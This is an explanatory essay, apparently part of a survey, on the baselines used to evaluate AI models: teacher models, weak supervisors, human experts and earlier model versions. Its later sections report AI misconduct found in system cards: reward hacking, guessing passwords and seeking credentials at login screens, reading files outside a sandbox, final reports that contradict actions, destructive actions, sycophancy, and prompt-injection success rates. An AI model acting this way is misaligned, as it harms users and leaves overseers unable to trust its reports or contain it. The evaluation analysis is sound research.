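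Conflicts can arise even when every prompt has one obvious teacher, because updates for one domain change parameters that the others use. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) reduces these conflicts by having additional teachers score the same response, then weakening the supervision and updates that conflict. This worked well for mathematics, medicine and programming. If the teachers disagreed about values, however, weakening both signals would tend to leave the student with the starting model's habits.

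### What else a student can inherit

A specialist has traits besides the skill its developers want, and some are easy to trace to its training. Motif's chat teacher received extra reward on Korean tasks for replies of 512 to 1,023 tokens, provided they met every other requirement. Such a reply earned 1.5, while an equally acceptable one of under 256 tokens earned 0.5. Distillation uses no length reward, but a student that imitates this teacher will also learn to favor longer replies. Solar's developers justify leaving rewards out of distillation on the grounds that each specialist's reward is already implicit in its probabilities, and this also applies to any mistakes in the reward.

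Other characteristics may pass from teacher to student without appearing in the training data. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue number sequences such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tuned a student on the continuations, which never mentioned cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically named cats. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and also in an open Qwen model. Another team found it in a Gemma model.

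The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A linear approximation shows why a shared base matters. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix that converts small changes in parameters into changes in output. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The part of that movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

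Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

This holds for every input, including lists of numbers. Imitating the teacher on one subject therefore never moves the student away from the teacher overall and usually moves it closer, which can give the student traits unrelated to the subject. A student with a different starting point has a different J, so the guarantee fails. The argument applies better to a teacher changed by training than to one that has only received a prompt, and it doesn't predict the size of the effect.

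In multi-teacher distillation, developers usually branch the student and the specialists from one model, which meets the shared-base condition. Merging specialists, as in the two recipes from November 2026, transfers part of Δ directly. If a programming specialist became more deceptive during training, the student might acquire that trait even if developers removed suspicious examples from the distillation data.

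Researchers dispute how serious this is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* studies open models, and its title attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original parameters unchanged. If that explanation is right, the risk should be smaller for models like Motif 3, whose developers updated most of the parameters directly during distillation. None of these experiments used several specialists to teach one student. A developer could check for the effect in that setting by testing each specialist outside its own domain, for instance measuring whether the mathematics teacher has become more sycophantic, and then testing the student for the same change.

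A student can learn a teacher's visible behaviour even if the two models don't share a base. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, the safety teacher passed on much of its resistance to attacks to a student with a different pretraining history. But distillation can lose behaviours, especially rare ones, so a student may learn how a specialist usually behaves without learning the good judgement it shows in rare cases.

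### Performance gap recovered

A closely related ratio comes from research on supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a small model stands in for a human supervisor and a large one for a future system that people can't fully check. As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) sets out the procedure, researchers fine-tune the small model on correct labels, then use its imperfect labels to fine-tune the large one. They also fine-tune a separate copy of the large model on correct labels, which serves as the ceiling. The measure is

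performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 70 and the ceiling 80, the student has recovered half the gap. The formula is the same as the one for recovery from a specialist, with the weak supervisor in place of the starting model. The ceiling model is in effect a specialist in the task, but the student never learns from it, so training doesn't pull the student towards that particular model.

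When GPT-4 learned language tasks from the labels of a model at GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half the performance gap between the two models. Adding a loss term that rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for training reward models, the task closest to alignment.

"Ceiling" is a misleading name, because the ceiling model is just the result of one training run. In the example above, the same student would have recovered 67% of the gap if that run had reached only 75, and 125% if it had reached 68. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) reports that in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment, a model with weak supervision surpassed a ceiling model trained on expert demonstrations.

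The measure gives automated researchers a clear number to improve. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that two people spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small Qwen models on a chat dataset. Claude agents then worked for five more days, a total of about 800 hours, and recovered 97% at a cost of about $18,000. Anthropic's technical account adds that the agents exploited the reward in ways the researchers hadn't expected. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gain vanished in production. A ratio near 1 means the student nearly matched one ceiling model on one test, and the method may not work as well on another model.

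A later paper of the same name, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), covers ten alignment failures, including deception, and replaces the ceiling model with perfect performance. It calls the measure "safety headroom closed". A method that raises a safety score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes 50% of the headroom, but it would recover 80% of the gap to a ceiling model that scores 85. A poor training run can't set the new standard too low, though perfect performance may be out of reach if some test items are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

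Training a ceiling model also requires correct labels, which people can't supply in the case that motivated this research, supervising a superhuman system. If they could, they wouldn't need weak supervision. Researchers can therefore calculate the gap recovered only on tasks where people already know the answers.

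## Human experts as the standard

People supply the correct answers that researchers use to calculate the performance gap recovered, but they can also be the reference point themselves. A model may be trained to imitate answers that people write, or judges may compare its work with a person's. Human scores can set the level a model must reach before anyone calls it expert. Human conduct can also set a norm, such as how often an adviser should tell people that they are in the wrong.

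### Summaries as target, zero point and opponent

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used one set of human-written summaries in several of these ways. Reddit users who post a long story often add a short summary. The OpenAI team kept about 123,000 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens and fine-tuned language models to imitate those summaries. Then they collected about 65,000 human comparisons between pairs of summaries, trained a reward model on them, and shifted its scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. A positive score meant the reward model rated a summary above the average human-written one.

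The zero point made the scores easier to read but, like any constant baseline, did not change which policy was best. Human writing influenced the training through the KL anchor instead, because the reference model was the fine-tuned model, which had learned to imitate people.

Paid labellers then compared the models' summaries with the human ones. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won 61% of its comparisons, while a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate won 43%. A 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback won about 65%, even after a correction for its longer summaries. A model can beat the people it learned from because imitation copies weak summaries as well as strong ones, whereas feedback only requires labellers to recognize which of two summaries is better.

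The human-written summaries were not especially strong, though. Labellers gave the top score on a seven-point scale to 23% of the Reddit users' summaries and 45% of the larger model's. On a standard set of news articles, they preferred an article's first three sentences to the human reference summary, so a model could beat those references by copying the start of each article.

### What a beaten reference can still measure

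A human reference remains useful as a fixed baseline after a model has surpassed it. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the same human-written ones. The policies first improved and then got worse through overoptimization, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices. Because the human summaries stayed the same, the decline had to come from the policies.

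Win rates become less informative as the lead grows. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first point of reward lead raises a summary's chance of beating its opponent from 50% to 73%, but the fifth raises it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. At that stage a developer learns more from testing the model on harder tasks, or from measuring how much time or money it needs to reach the human score.

### The average, the panel and the best

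"Human level" can mean several different levels, even with the same people and the same test. Suppose every expert answers 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, their mistakes are independent, and a model answers 90% correctly.

| Human reference | Accuracy | The model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 80.0% | 10 points ahead |
| Majority of three experts | 89.6% | About level |
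| Majority of five experts | 94.2% | 4 points behind |
| At least one of three experts correct | 99.2% | 9 points behind |

Real experts share textbooks and habits, so their mistakes overlap and a panel gains less than the table shows. The last row also assumes someone can tell which of the three is right.

When there is no answer key, researchers often use the majority view of an expert panel as the standard. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) did this in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* to check an automated judge of how chatbots affect users' well-being. The judge agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of the reviewed cases, but agreement is not quite the same as being right. Experts also don't always agree with one another, and in the summarization project, the researchers chose the same summary as a colleague only 73% of the time.

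The number of experts also matters. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a study with 15 experts has the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 14 points between their average and a model's score. Detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 125 experts, and few studies of specialists can recruit that many.

### TasteVal

A recent comparison of models with AI researchers illustrates the choice between the average and the best expert as the standard. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) sets eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting data to train a small language model. The model or person under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code for everyone. Each attempt has 40 hours on one high-end processor.

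Jaffe and Sherburn give the model a multiplier, which is a ratio of computing times. They take the final score of the weaker attempt and compare how long the expert and the model each took to reach it. If the expert needs all 40 hours and the model passes the same score after 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

The human baseline came from 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This figure averages the model's results over repeated runs, up to six per problem, so it compares a typical run by the model with the best available human attempt. The baseline also combines the best attempts on eight different problems, and no individual expert is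 known to have performed at that level on all of them, just as no single specialist model in the last section held all the best scores.

An average-expert baseline would make the model's lead larger. Jaffe and Sherburn don't give one, but we can estimate the effect. If each expert attempted one problem, there were about three experts per problem. If their efficiency also follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation equal to a factor of two, the best of three would be about 1.8 times as efficient as the typical expert. Opus 5.5 would then be about 4.1 times as efficient as the typical expert. Claude Opus 4.8, which was 0.84 times as efficient as the best attempts, would be about 1.5 times as efficient as the typical expert. The multiplier of leading models has recently doubled every three months, so changing the baseline would make the date when models reached "human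 level" about two and a half months earlier.

The choice of measure makes an even larger difference. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final results regardless of speed, on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert attempt scores 1. Opus 5.5 scored 1.14. It reached the experts' level much sooner than they did but was only modestly ahead by the end of the 40 hours.

The experts' working conditions were generous in some ways. They were first paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading, and the median expert then worked 67 hours. The average human attempt cost $9,123, with labour valued at $119 an hour, compared with $282 for Opus 5.5. However, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. TasteVal therefore compares the model with an unaided expert, while a laboratory deciding how to staff a project would want to compare it with an expert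 who has AI help.

The problems also suited the models, because each came with a quick and reliable score to improve. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring from Claude Opus 5.0 on four problems, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never faced that harder version, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model would compare with them under equal conditions. Neither score captures a difference in method that appears in the transcripts. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs and then ignored improvements smaller than that variation, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

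### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counts how often judges consider the result at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5.

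The model that was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts on TasteVal matched a single professional on only about a fifth of freelance projects. These results are compatible because the two benchmarks measure different things. TasteVal isolates one skill, leaves the coding to another agent and gives credit for partial progress. The index requires a complete piece of work and counts a project that is nearly good enough as a failure.

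If judges simply compared quality, a second professional as good as the first would score about 50% on this index, or somewhat higher because ties count as successes, so 100% would be too high a standard for human level. By that reasoning, the agent's score of 41.3% is fairly close to parity on average. The agent is still far from reliable, since a client who hired it would get inferior work on most projects.

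### What to report about a human baseline

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should disclose when it tests a model for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Their standard is for judging the reporting, not the quality of the test, and most of its rules on human baselines would apply to tests in any subject.

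| | Minimum | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number, qualifications and field | How the developer recruited them, and any likely bias |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any differences from the model's test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and tools available | Incentives and the time people actually spent |
| No human baseline | The reason, and another point of comparison | Support for the reason, and the strengths and weaknesses of the alternative |

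Several of these rules draw on a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues, which McCaslin and colleagues cite when describing some common faults in such baselines. Samples are often so small that the baseline is mostly noise. Some developers describe a model as above the human average without saying which humans they mean. Others give people a shortened test to save money, which makes their scores hard to compare with the model's. The review recommends calculating the necessary sample size in advance and paying participants enough that they try hard.

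Poor motivation lowers the human score, which makes the model look more capable by comparison. This helps a developer advertise the model, but in a test for dangerous capabilities it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Some developers also use human baselines in their risk thresholds, where this kind of error could change a release decision.

Jaffe and Sherburn's paper would do well on most of these points, since it gives the experts' number, background, time, tools and cost. Its weak point is how it handles uncertainty in the human results. The confidence interval around 2.3 comes from resampling the problems and the models' runs, while each problem's best human attempt stays fixed. The interval therefore doesn't directly account for the chance that a different two or three experts would have produced a better or worse attempt.

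### Human advice as a norm for flattery

A norm for conduct is harder to establish than one for test scores, because how best to behave is often a matter of opinion. In *Social Sycophancy*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' answers to 3,027 open-ended personal advice questions with answers people had already given. Their benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures how far an answer protects the user's self-image. GPT-4o labeled both sets of answers, and its labels agreed with the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time.

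| Behaviour | Human answers | Average of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without criticism | 22% | 76% |
| Hedges or softens its advice | 20% | 87% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not a change in the situation | 17% | 53% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the question | 60% | 90% |

The human column describes what people did and is not an ideal. Accepting a question's assumptions is often sensible, and people did it most of the time. Some of the difference may also come from the setting, since a one-line forum reply has little room for reassurance.

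For a clearer standard, the team used a Reddit community in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The test had 4,000 posts, and the community had blamed the writer in half of them. When the models had to choose a verdict, they wrongly cleared an average of 44% of the blamed writers.

A model that blamed everyone would score best on that figure alone. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly cleared only 18% of the writers whom the community had blamed, the lowest rate of the eight models, but it blamed 47% of those whom the community had cleared. GPT-4o wrongly cleared 52% and wrongly blamed 5%, and was more accurate overall. Which model behaves more like people depends on how much each kind of error matters.

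The "community" verdict is also a particular choice of human standard. The benchmark takes it from the top comment on each post, which is the most popular answer and may differ from what a typical reader thinks. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts where this verdict went against the writer, and found that the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure in that comparison is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts this way. If a quarter of individual readers disagreed with the top comment, the fair figure for an individual human adviser would be 25%.

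### Comparing a model with itself

A model can depart from the community's verdict because it flatters the user or because it honestly judges the case differently. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* by using the model's own opinion as the baseline instead of the human norm. They showed seven models 200 posts from the same community, once as a story about an unnamed narrator and once as a message from the user. In the story version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found the narrator in the wrong in 94% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in 58%, so the models' standards differed widely even when there was no user to flatter.

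All seven models became more lenient when the narrator was the user. Claude withheld 27.7% of its critical judgements and Llama 3.3 withheld 46.3%, while changes in the opposite direction were rare. On these posts, telling Gemini 2.5 Flash about the user's emotional state raised the rate at which it withheld critical judgements by a further 17 to 25 percentage points.

Suppose the community blames 100 writers. A model blames 80 of them when it reads about them as strangers, but only 50 when they are its users. Measured against the community's verdicts, the model's error rate with its users is 50%. Comparing the model's two sets of verdicts shows that flattery accounts for 30 of those 50 cases and a difference in judgement for the other 20. However, comparing a model only with itself would reveal no problem in a model that excused everybody equally.

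*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, November 2026) includes another test that relies less on human verdicts. The researchers describe each conflict twice, once from each side, and ask the model for a verdict on the speaker. A model that clears both speakers counts as sycophantic. This assumes that somebody was at fault, which isn't true of every quarrel. DeepSeek-V4-Flash cleared both speakers in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface, but in only 43.0% through the consumer app.

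The other three models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, were more sycophantic in their consumer apps than through the programming interface. Across all the ELEPHANT measures, the rate rose from 63.6% to 81.6% for ChatGPT and from 45.4% to 63.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Researchers who test through the programming interface, as most do, could therefore find a model close to the human norm while ordinary users get more flattering answers. Klem and Peters also caution that the Reddit verdicts come from one online culture and are not objective moral truth.

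### Is it enough to err no more than people do?

Developers sometimes have to decide whether a model with known faults is good enough, and the human error rate is a natural limit. Advisers, drivers and doctors all make mistakes, and society already tolerates a certain rate of them and handles them through second opinions, appeals and insurance. If a model does the same job with fewer mistakes, rejecting it because it isn't perfect leaves people worse off.

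A study of peer pressure partly supports this argument but also shows its limits. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, told 12 open models that seven other participants had all given the same wrong answer. The models abandoned their own judgement for that answer 13.3% of the time, compared with about 32% for people in the human experiments that the study builds on. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models conform less than people do.

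However, the models don't respond to an ally as people do. In the classic experiments, a single ally who gave the right answer cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. The researchers gave the models allies too, and labelled each participant as a member of the model's own group or of another. When the majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.7% without an ally, 16.4% with an ally from the same group, and 21.4% with an ally from the other group. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced conformity and removed most of these effects. Even if models make fewer errors than people, a safeguard designed for human error, such as relying on one dissenter to correct a committee, could fail with models that answer directly.

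A second opinion is more useful when the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If two people each miss a problem 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it 1% of the time. Two copies of one model may miss the same problems, in which case the combined rate stays at 10%. Models from different developers may also share faults if they learned from similar data.

Correlation also changes how harm is distributed. Suppose each of 1,000 human advisers has a 1% chance of holding some dangerous misconception. About ten will have it, and the other 990 advisers' clients will be safe. If one model with the same 1% chance replaces them all, the expected number of people affected is unchanged, but there is a 1% chance that every client gets the bad advice. People can usually cope better with a small, steady number of errors than with many at once.

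A model's low cost can also increase total harm, even if its error rate equals an expert's, because people can buy more work. At TasteVal's prices, a laboratory could buy about 32 attempts by Opus 5.5 for the cost of one by an expert. If it did, and the model made serious mistakes at the same rate as the expert, there would be about 32 times as many mistakes to find.

A model can also learn human faults. ELEPHANT's first study examined 1,404 requests for advice in datasets that developers use for preference training. The responses people preferred contained significantly more reassurance and more hedging than those they rejected. People who write advice and people who judge it therefore set different standards. A developer who trains on the judges' choices may move a model away from how human advisers behave.

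The judges may reward responses that don't serve them well. In the experiments by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with either a flattering model or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering model rated its responses 9% higher in quality, felt 25% more strongly that they had been in the right, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. That willingness was a stated intention, not observed behaviour.

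A model can exaggerate a human bias while its overall error rate looks ordinary. ELEPHANT tested models on Reddit posts, including some whose writers the community had blamed. On those posts, the models recognized the writer's fault more often when the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend, and excused it more often when the post mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The human verdicts showed the same bias, but less strongly. To find this, a developer has to compare what kinds of mistakes people and models make and whom those mistakes affect, as well as how many they make.

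## Earlier versions of a model as the standard

Recruiting enough experts for a reliable human baseline is slow and expensive. A developer's previous model is cheap to test, and the developer can give it the same test as the new one as often as it likes. Comparing the two also shows customers what they would gain or lose by upgrading. But developers also use older models to train and test new ones, so a weakness in the old model can carry over both to its successor and to the test that should have revealed it.

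### How older models shape their successors

Existing models write many of the example answers used in fine-tuning, and Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the training material for Claude Mythos 5.1. A new model trained on an old model's answers learns its faults along with its skills, so developers usually filter the examples. Suppose 20% of the old model's answers contain an unsupported guess. If a filter removes three quarters of these flawed answers and keeps all the sound ones, 5.9% of the remaining answers are flawed. If the old model does the filtering and detects only a quarter of its own unsupported guesses, 15.8% are flawed.

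Developers also use older models as graders. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, a language model picks the better of two responses according to written principles, and its choices train the reward model. Claude Opus 4.8 screened Mythos 5.1's training episodes for cheating. Mythos 5 was the judge in the main alignment audit, so it scored its own behaviour as well as that of Mythos 5.1. A judge may favour work that resembles its own. Mythos 5.1 was a little more generous to a transcript if its instructions named Claude as the author, a bias that Anthropic had not seen in a new Claude model since Opus 4.7. This bias would matter if Anthropic made Mythos 5.1 the judge of the next model.

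Before training, developers also use models to search the training tasks for ways to cheat. Anthropic had checked its computer-use tasks with older models, which missed some of the shortcuts that Mythos 5.1 found. A few tasks showed a login screen without supplying a password, and training rewarded the model for guessing common ones. When Anthropic rechecked every computer-use environment, about half either encouraged hacking or allowed it. The company removed these environments from future runs, but Mythos 5.1 had already trained on them. Anthropic has since found that weaker models can discover more of these opportunities to hack when given much more computing time and better instructions.

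### One model and several predecessors

Anthropic releases Claude models in several classes, including Sonnet, Opus and Mythos, so a new model can have several plausible predecessors. For example, Mythos 5.1's overall audit score was slightly worse than Opus 5's but better than Mythos 5's and Sonnet 5's. The overall score also combines improvements and regressions. Compared with Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily but was less likely to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task.

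Earlier launches had the same ambiguity. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but worse than recent Opus and Mythos models, and said Mythos 5 behaved roughly like Opus 4.8. A reader could trace such comparisons through several releases without learning how often any of the models misbehaves.

The audit can't fill this gap. It runs each model through about 4,100 sessions based on 2,100 scenarios. The judge scores nearly every transcript on several dozen dimensions, including ones that have little to do with the scenario, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a score for political propaganda. The average therefore depends heavily on the mix of scenarios, and Anthropic calls the scores "valuable primarily for comparing models".

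Absolute rates are available for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded against models that could reason before answering but did not have Anthropic's additional detectors. The first row shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

| Test | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | Sonnet 5 |
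|---|---|---|---|---|
| External benchmark, 15 attempts | 1.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 | not given |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 9.26 | 2.68 | 9.70 | 0.30 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87 | 90.93 | 86.87 | 19.47 |
| Computer use | 0.07 | 0.18 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| Web browsing | 2.64 | 2.09 | 6.04 | 0.28 |

Fable 5.1 was more robust than Fable 5 on every test, though only narrowly against the earlier coding attacker. It had mixed results against Opus 5, and Sonnet 5 was more robust on three of the four tests for which the table gives figures for both Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic could accurately describe Fable 5.1 as its most robust Fable model even though the stronger coding attacker succeeded in more than half its attempts. That attacker had trained on the test scenarios and had 200 tries at each, so ordinary users would face a much lower risk. With the detectors on, the attacker's success rate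 fell to 12.8%.

The coding figures also depend on an older model, because Opus 4.8 answers whenever a safety classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1 as related to hacking. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. No attacks succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but with so few requests, its true rate could still be as high as 0.8%. The classifier may also have passed it the easier requests. The combined figure is the right one for customers, who get the same substitution, but it is weak evidence of whether training improved the new model.

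### What the absolute rates add

Anthropic's review of training episodes includes rates for several kinds of misconduct. The ranges for earlier models cover different sets of releases, and the first four rows are percentages of training episodes.

| Behaviour | Mythos 5.1 | Earlier Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating that earned a reward, coding tasks | 0.06 | 0.12 to 0.44 |
| Attempted cheating, shared tasks | about 20 | up to 28 |
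| Final report contradicts what the model did | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.59 |
| Misuse of credentials, older tasks | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Seeking credentials at a login screen, separate test | 100 | 100 |

Compared with its predecessors, Mythos 5.1 looks good in the first row and unchanged in the last, where every production model that Anthropic tested tried to obtain credentials every time. A list of differences between the models would omit this shared fault. Using only the older tasks would also have hidden credential misuse. Mythos 5.1 had no flagged cases on those tasks, but its rate over its full training mix, which included newer tasks, was 0.43%, counting attempts that the model abandoned.

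An outside tester found another fault that Fable 5.1 shared with the older Fable 5. In one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 used a weakness in the tester's system to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The tester then searched its records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. Opus 5 took the test only after the tester had fixed the weakness, so its clean result doesn't show that it would have behaved better.

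A fall in the rate of misconduct doesn't guarantee a fall in risk either. *Overview*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the rate of destructive actions fell from 25% to 0.8% over two generations, yet says the model poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any Anthropic model so far. Both can be true because people may give a more capable model many more opportunities to cause damage, and each destructive action may do more harm.

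### Test sets built from old failures

The choice of test questions can favour a new model over earlier ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with earlier models on Production Benchmarks, sets of difficult conversations based on real use. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. If the comparison includes those same models, they start at a disadvantage, because the questions were chosen from cases they handled badly. This is still a sensible way to find problems worth fixing, and OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic.

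Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each fails 10% of 1,000 prompts. A developer retests both on the 100 prompts that the old model failed. The table shows their expected scores.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 prompts | 90% | 90% |
| The old model's 100 failures, using its original answers | 0% | 90% |
| The same 100, old model rerun, failures random | 90% | 90% |
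| The same 100, old model rerun, failures tied to particular prompts | 0% | 90% |

The new model appears to fix 90% of the old one's failures without being any better. If the failures were random, rerunning the old model on the prompts it failed removes this bias, because it would also pass about 90% of them the second time. If each model instead consistently fails its own set of prompts, rerunning doesn't help. The old model would fail the same 100 prompts again, while the new model would mostly fail prompts among the other 900. Real failures are a mixture of the two kinds, so a rerun corrects only part of the bias.

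To remove the rest of the bias, the developer must either choose prompts without looking at the old model's answers or compare two models that are both newer than the test set. A test made only from the old model's successes would have the opposite bias, since an equally good new model would score 90% against the old model's recorded 100%.

Rerunning earlier models also corrects for changes in the test. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest versions of earlier models and warns that scores in previous system cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and data have changed. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports one such correction, for runs in earlier cards that were labelled "without thinking" but had allowed the Claude 5 models to reason before answering.

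Selection is especially strong when the tests are attacks. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's refusals, came from attacker models instructed to defeat past GPT models, so OpenAI expected the older models to do worse. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. These prompts test whether Astra's defences extend beyond attacks it has seen, but the older models are still at a disadvantage if both attackers were targeting them. In a separate account of Astra's development, OpenAI reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 8.5% failure rate is useful to know whatever caused the 32.5-point gap.

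Gray Swan built the external benchmark in the table of injection attacks from attacks that people submitted in public competitions. Models that were targets in those competitions tend to score worse, so Anthropic leaves them out of its comparison. Dropping some older models allowed it to add 670 attacks but shortened the historical record.

### Win rates that depend on the opponent

Developers often judge which of two responses is better instead of giving each an absolute score. In an offline test, a person or a judge model compares the new model's answers with the old one's, and a win rate of 50% means no overall change. In an A/B test, the developer randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one, then compares their ratings or later use.

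People often treat a win rate against one opponent as a measure of general quality, which requires judgements to be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. But three models can form a cycle even when the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of three kinds of request.

| Request | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | A | B | C |
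| Programming | B | C | A |
| Personal advice | C | A | B |

A beats B on factual questions and personal advice, so it wins 67% of their comparisons. B wins 67% against C, and C wins 67% against A. If C is the predecessor, B looks like a clear improvement and A like a regression. If B is the predecessor, A looks like the improvement and C like the regression.

Judge models add inconsistencies of their own. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, examined AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed baseline. They found that the judges' preferences were not transitive and that the ranking of models changed with the baseline. They instead compared every model with every other in a round-robin tournament, then used a Bradley–Terry model to give each one a single score. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which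 ranks models by human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4% on one measure and from 82.1% to 86.3% on another.

So the usual choice of baseline had not badly distorted the overall ranking. The choice matters more in a launch decision, which may depend on two or three close candidates. A single score also can't represent a cycle. In the example, the tournament would rate A, B and C equally, although a programmer would have good reason to prefer B.

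### Safety arguments that proceed by small steps

Safety reports also use findings about earlier models to support conclusions about later ones. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) studied Claude Opus 4 closely and set conditions for extending the report's conclusions to later models. Opus 4.1 met them, but Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 did not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The others are experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how the company trained the models in question, and direct assessment of their alignment. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and tendencies could change suddenly with scale.

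An argument by comparison inherits any mistake in the earlier assessment. In July 2026, Anthropic supported its case for Opus 5 partly by citing the very low alignment risk it had assigned to Fable 5. By September, Anthropic had raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It did so even though Mythos 5.1 had done better than Mythos 5 in the audit.

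A gradual decline can also go undetected when each model is compared only with its predecessor. Suppose a model fails 5% of 1,000 safety prompts, each successor fails one percentage point more, and the developer delays a release only if the increase is statistically significant. Each release has roughly a 12% to 16% chance of being delayed. There is about a 48% chance that five releases in a row pass, which would double the failure rate to 10%. Comparing the fifth successor with the original would almost certainly reveal the change, as would a fixed limit of, say, 7%. A developer can guard against gradual decline by keeping one old model as a permanent reference and comparing each new model with both it and the latest predecessor.

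Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, raises a related worry about capabilities in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). He cites a biology exercise in which teams worked with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 didn't cross Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but he asks what result would have, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

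### Comparisons across generations

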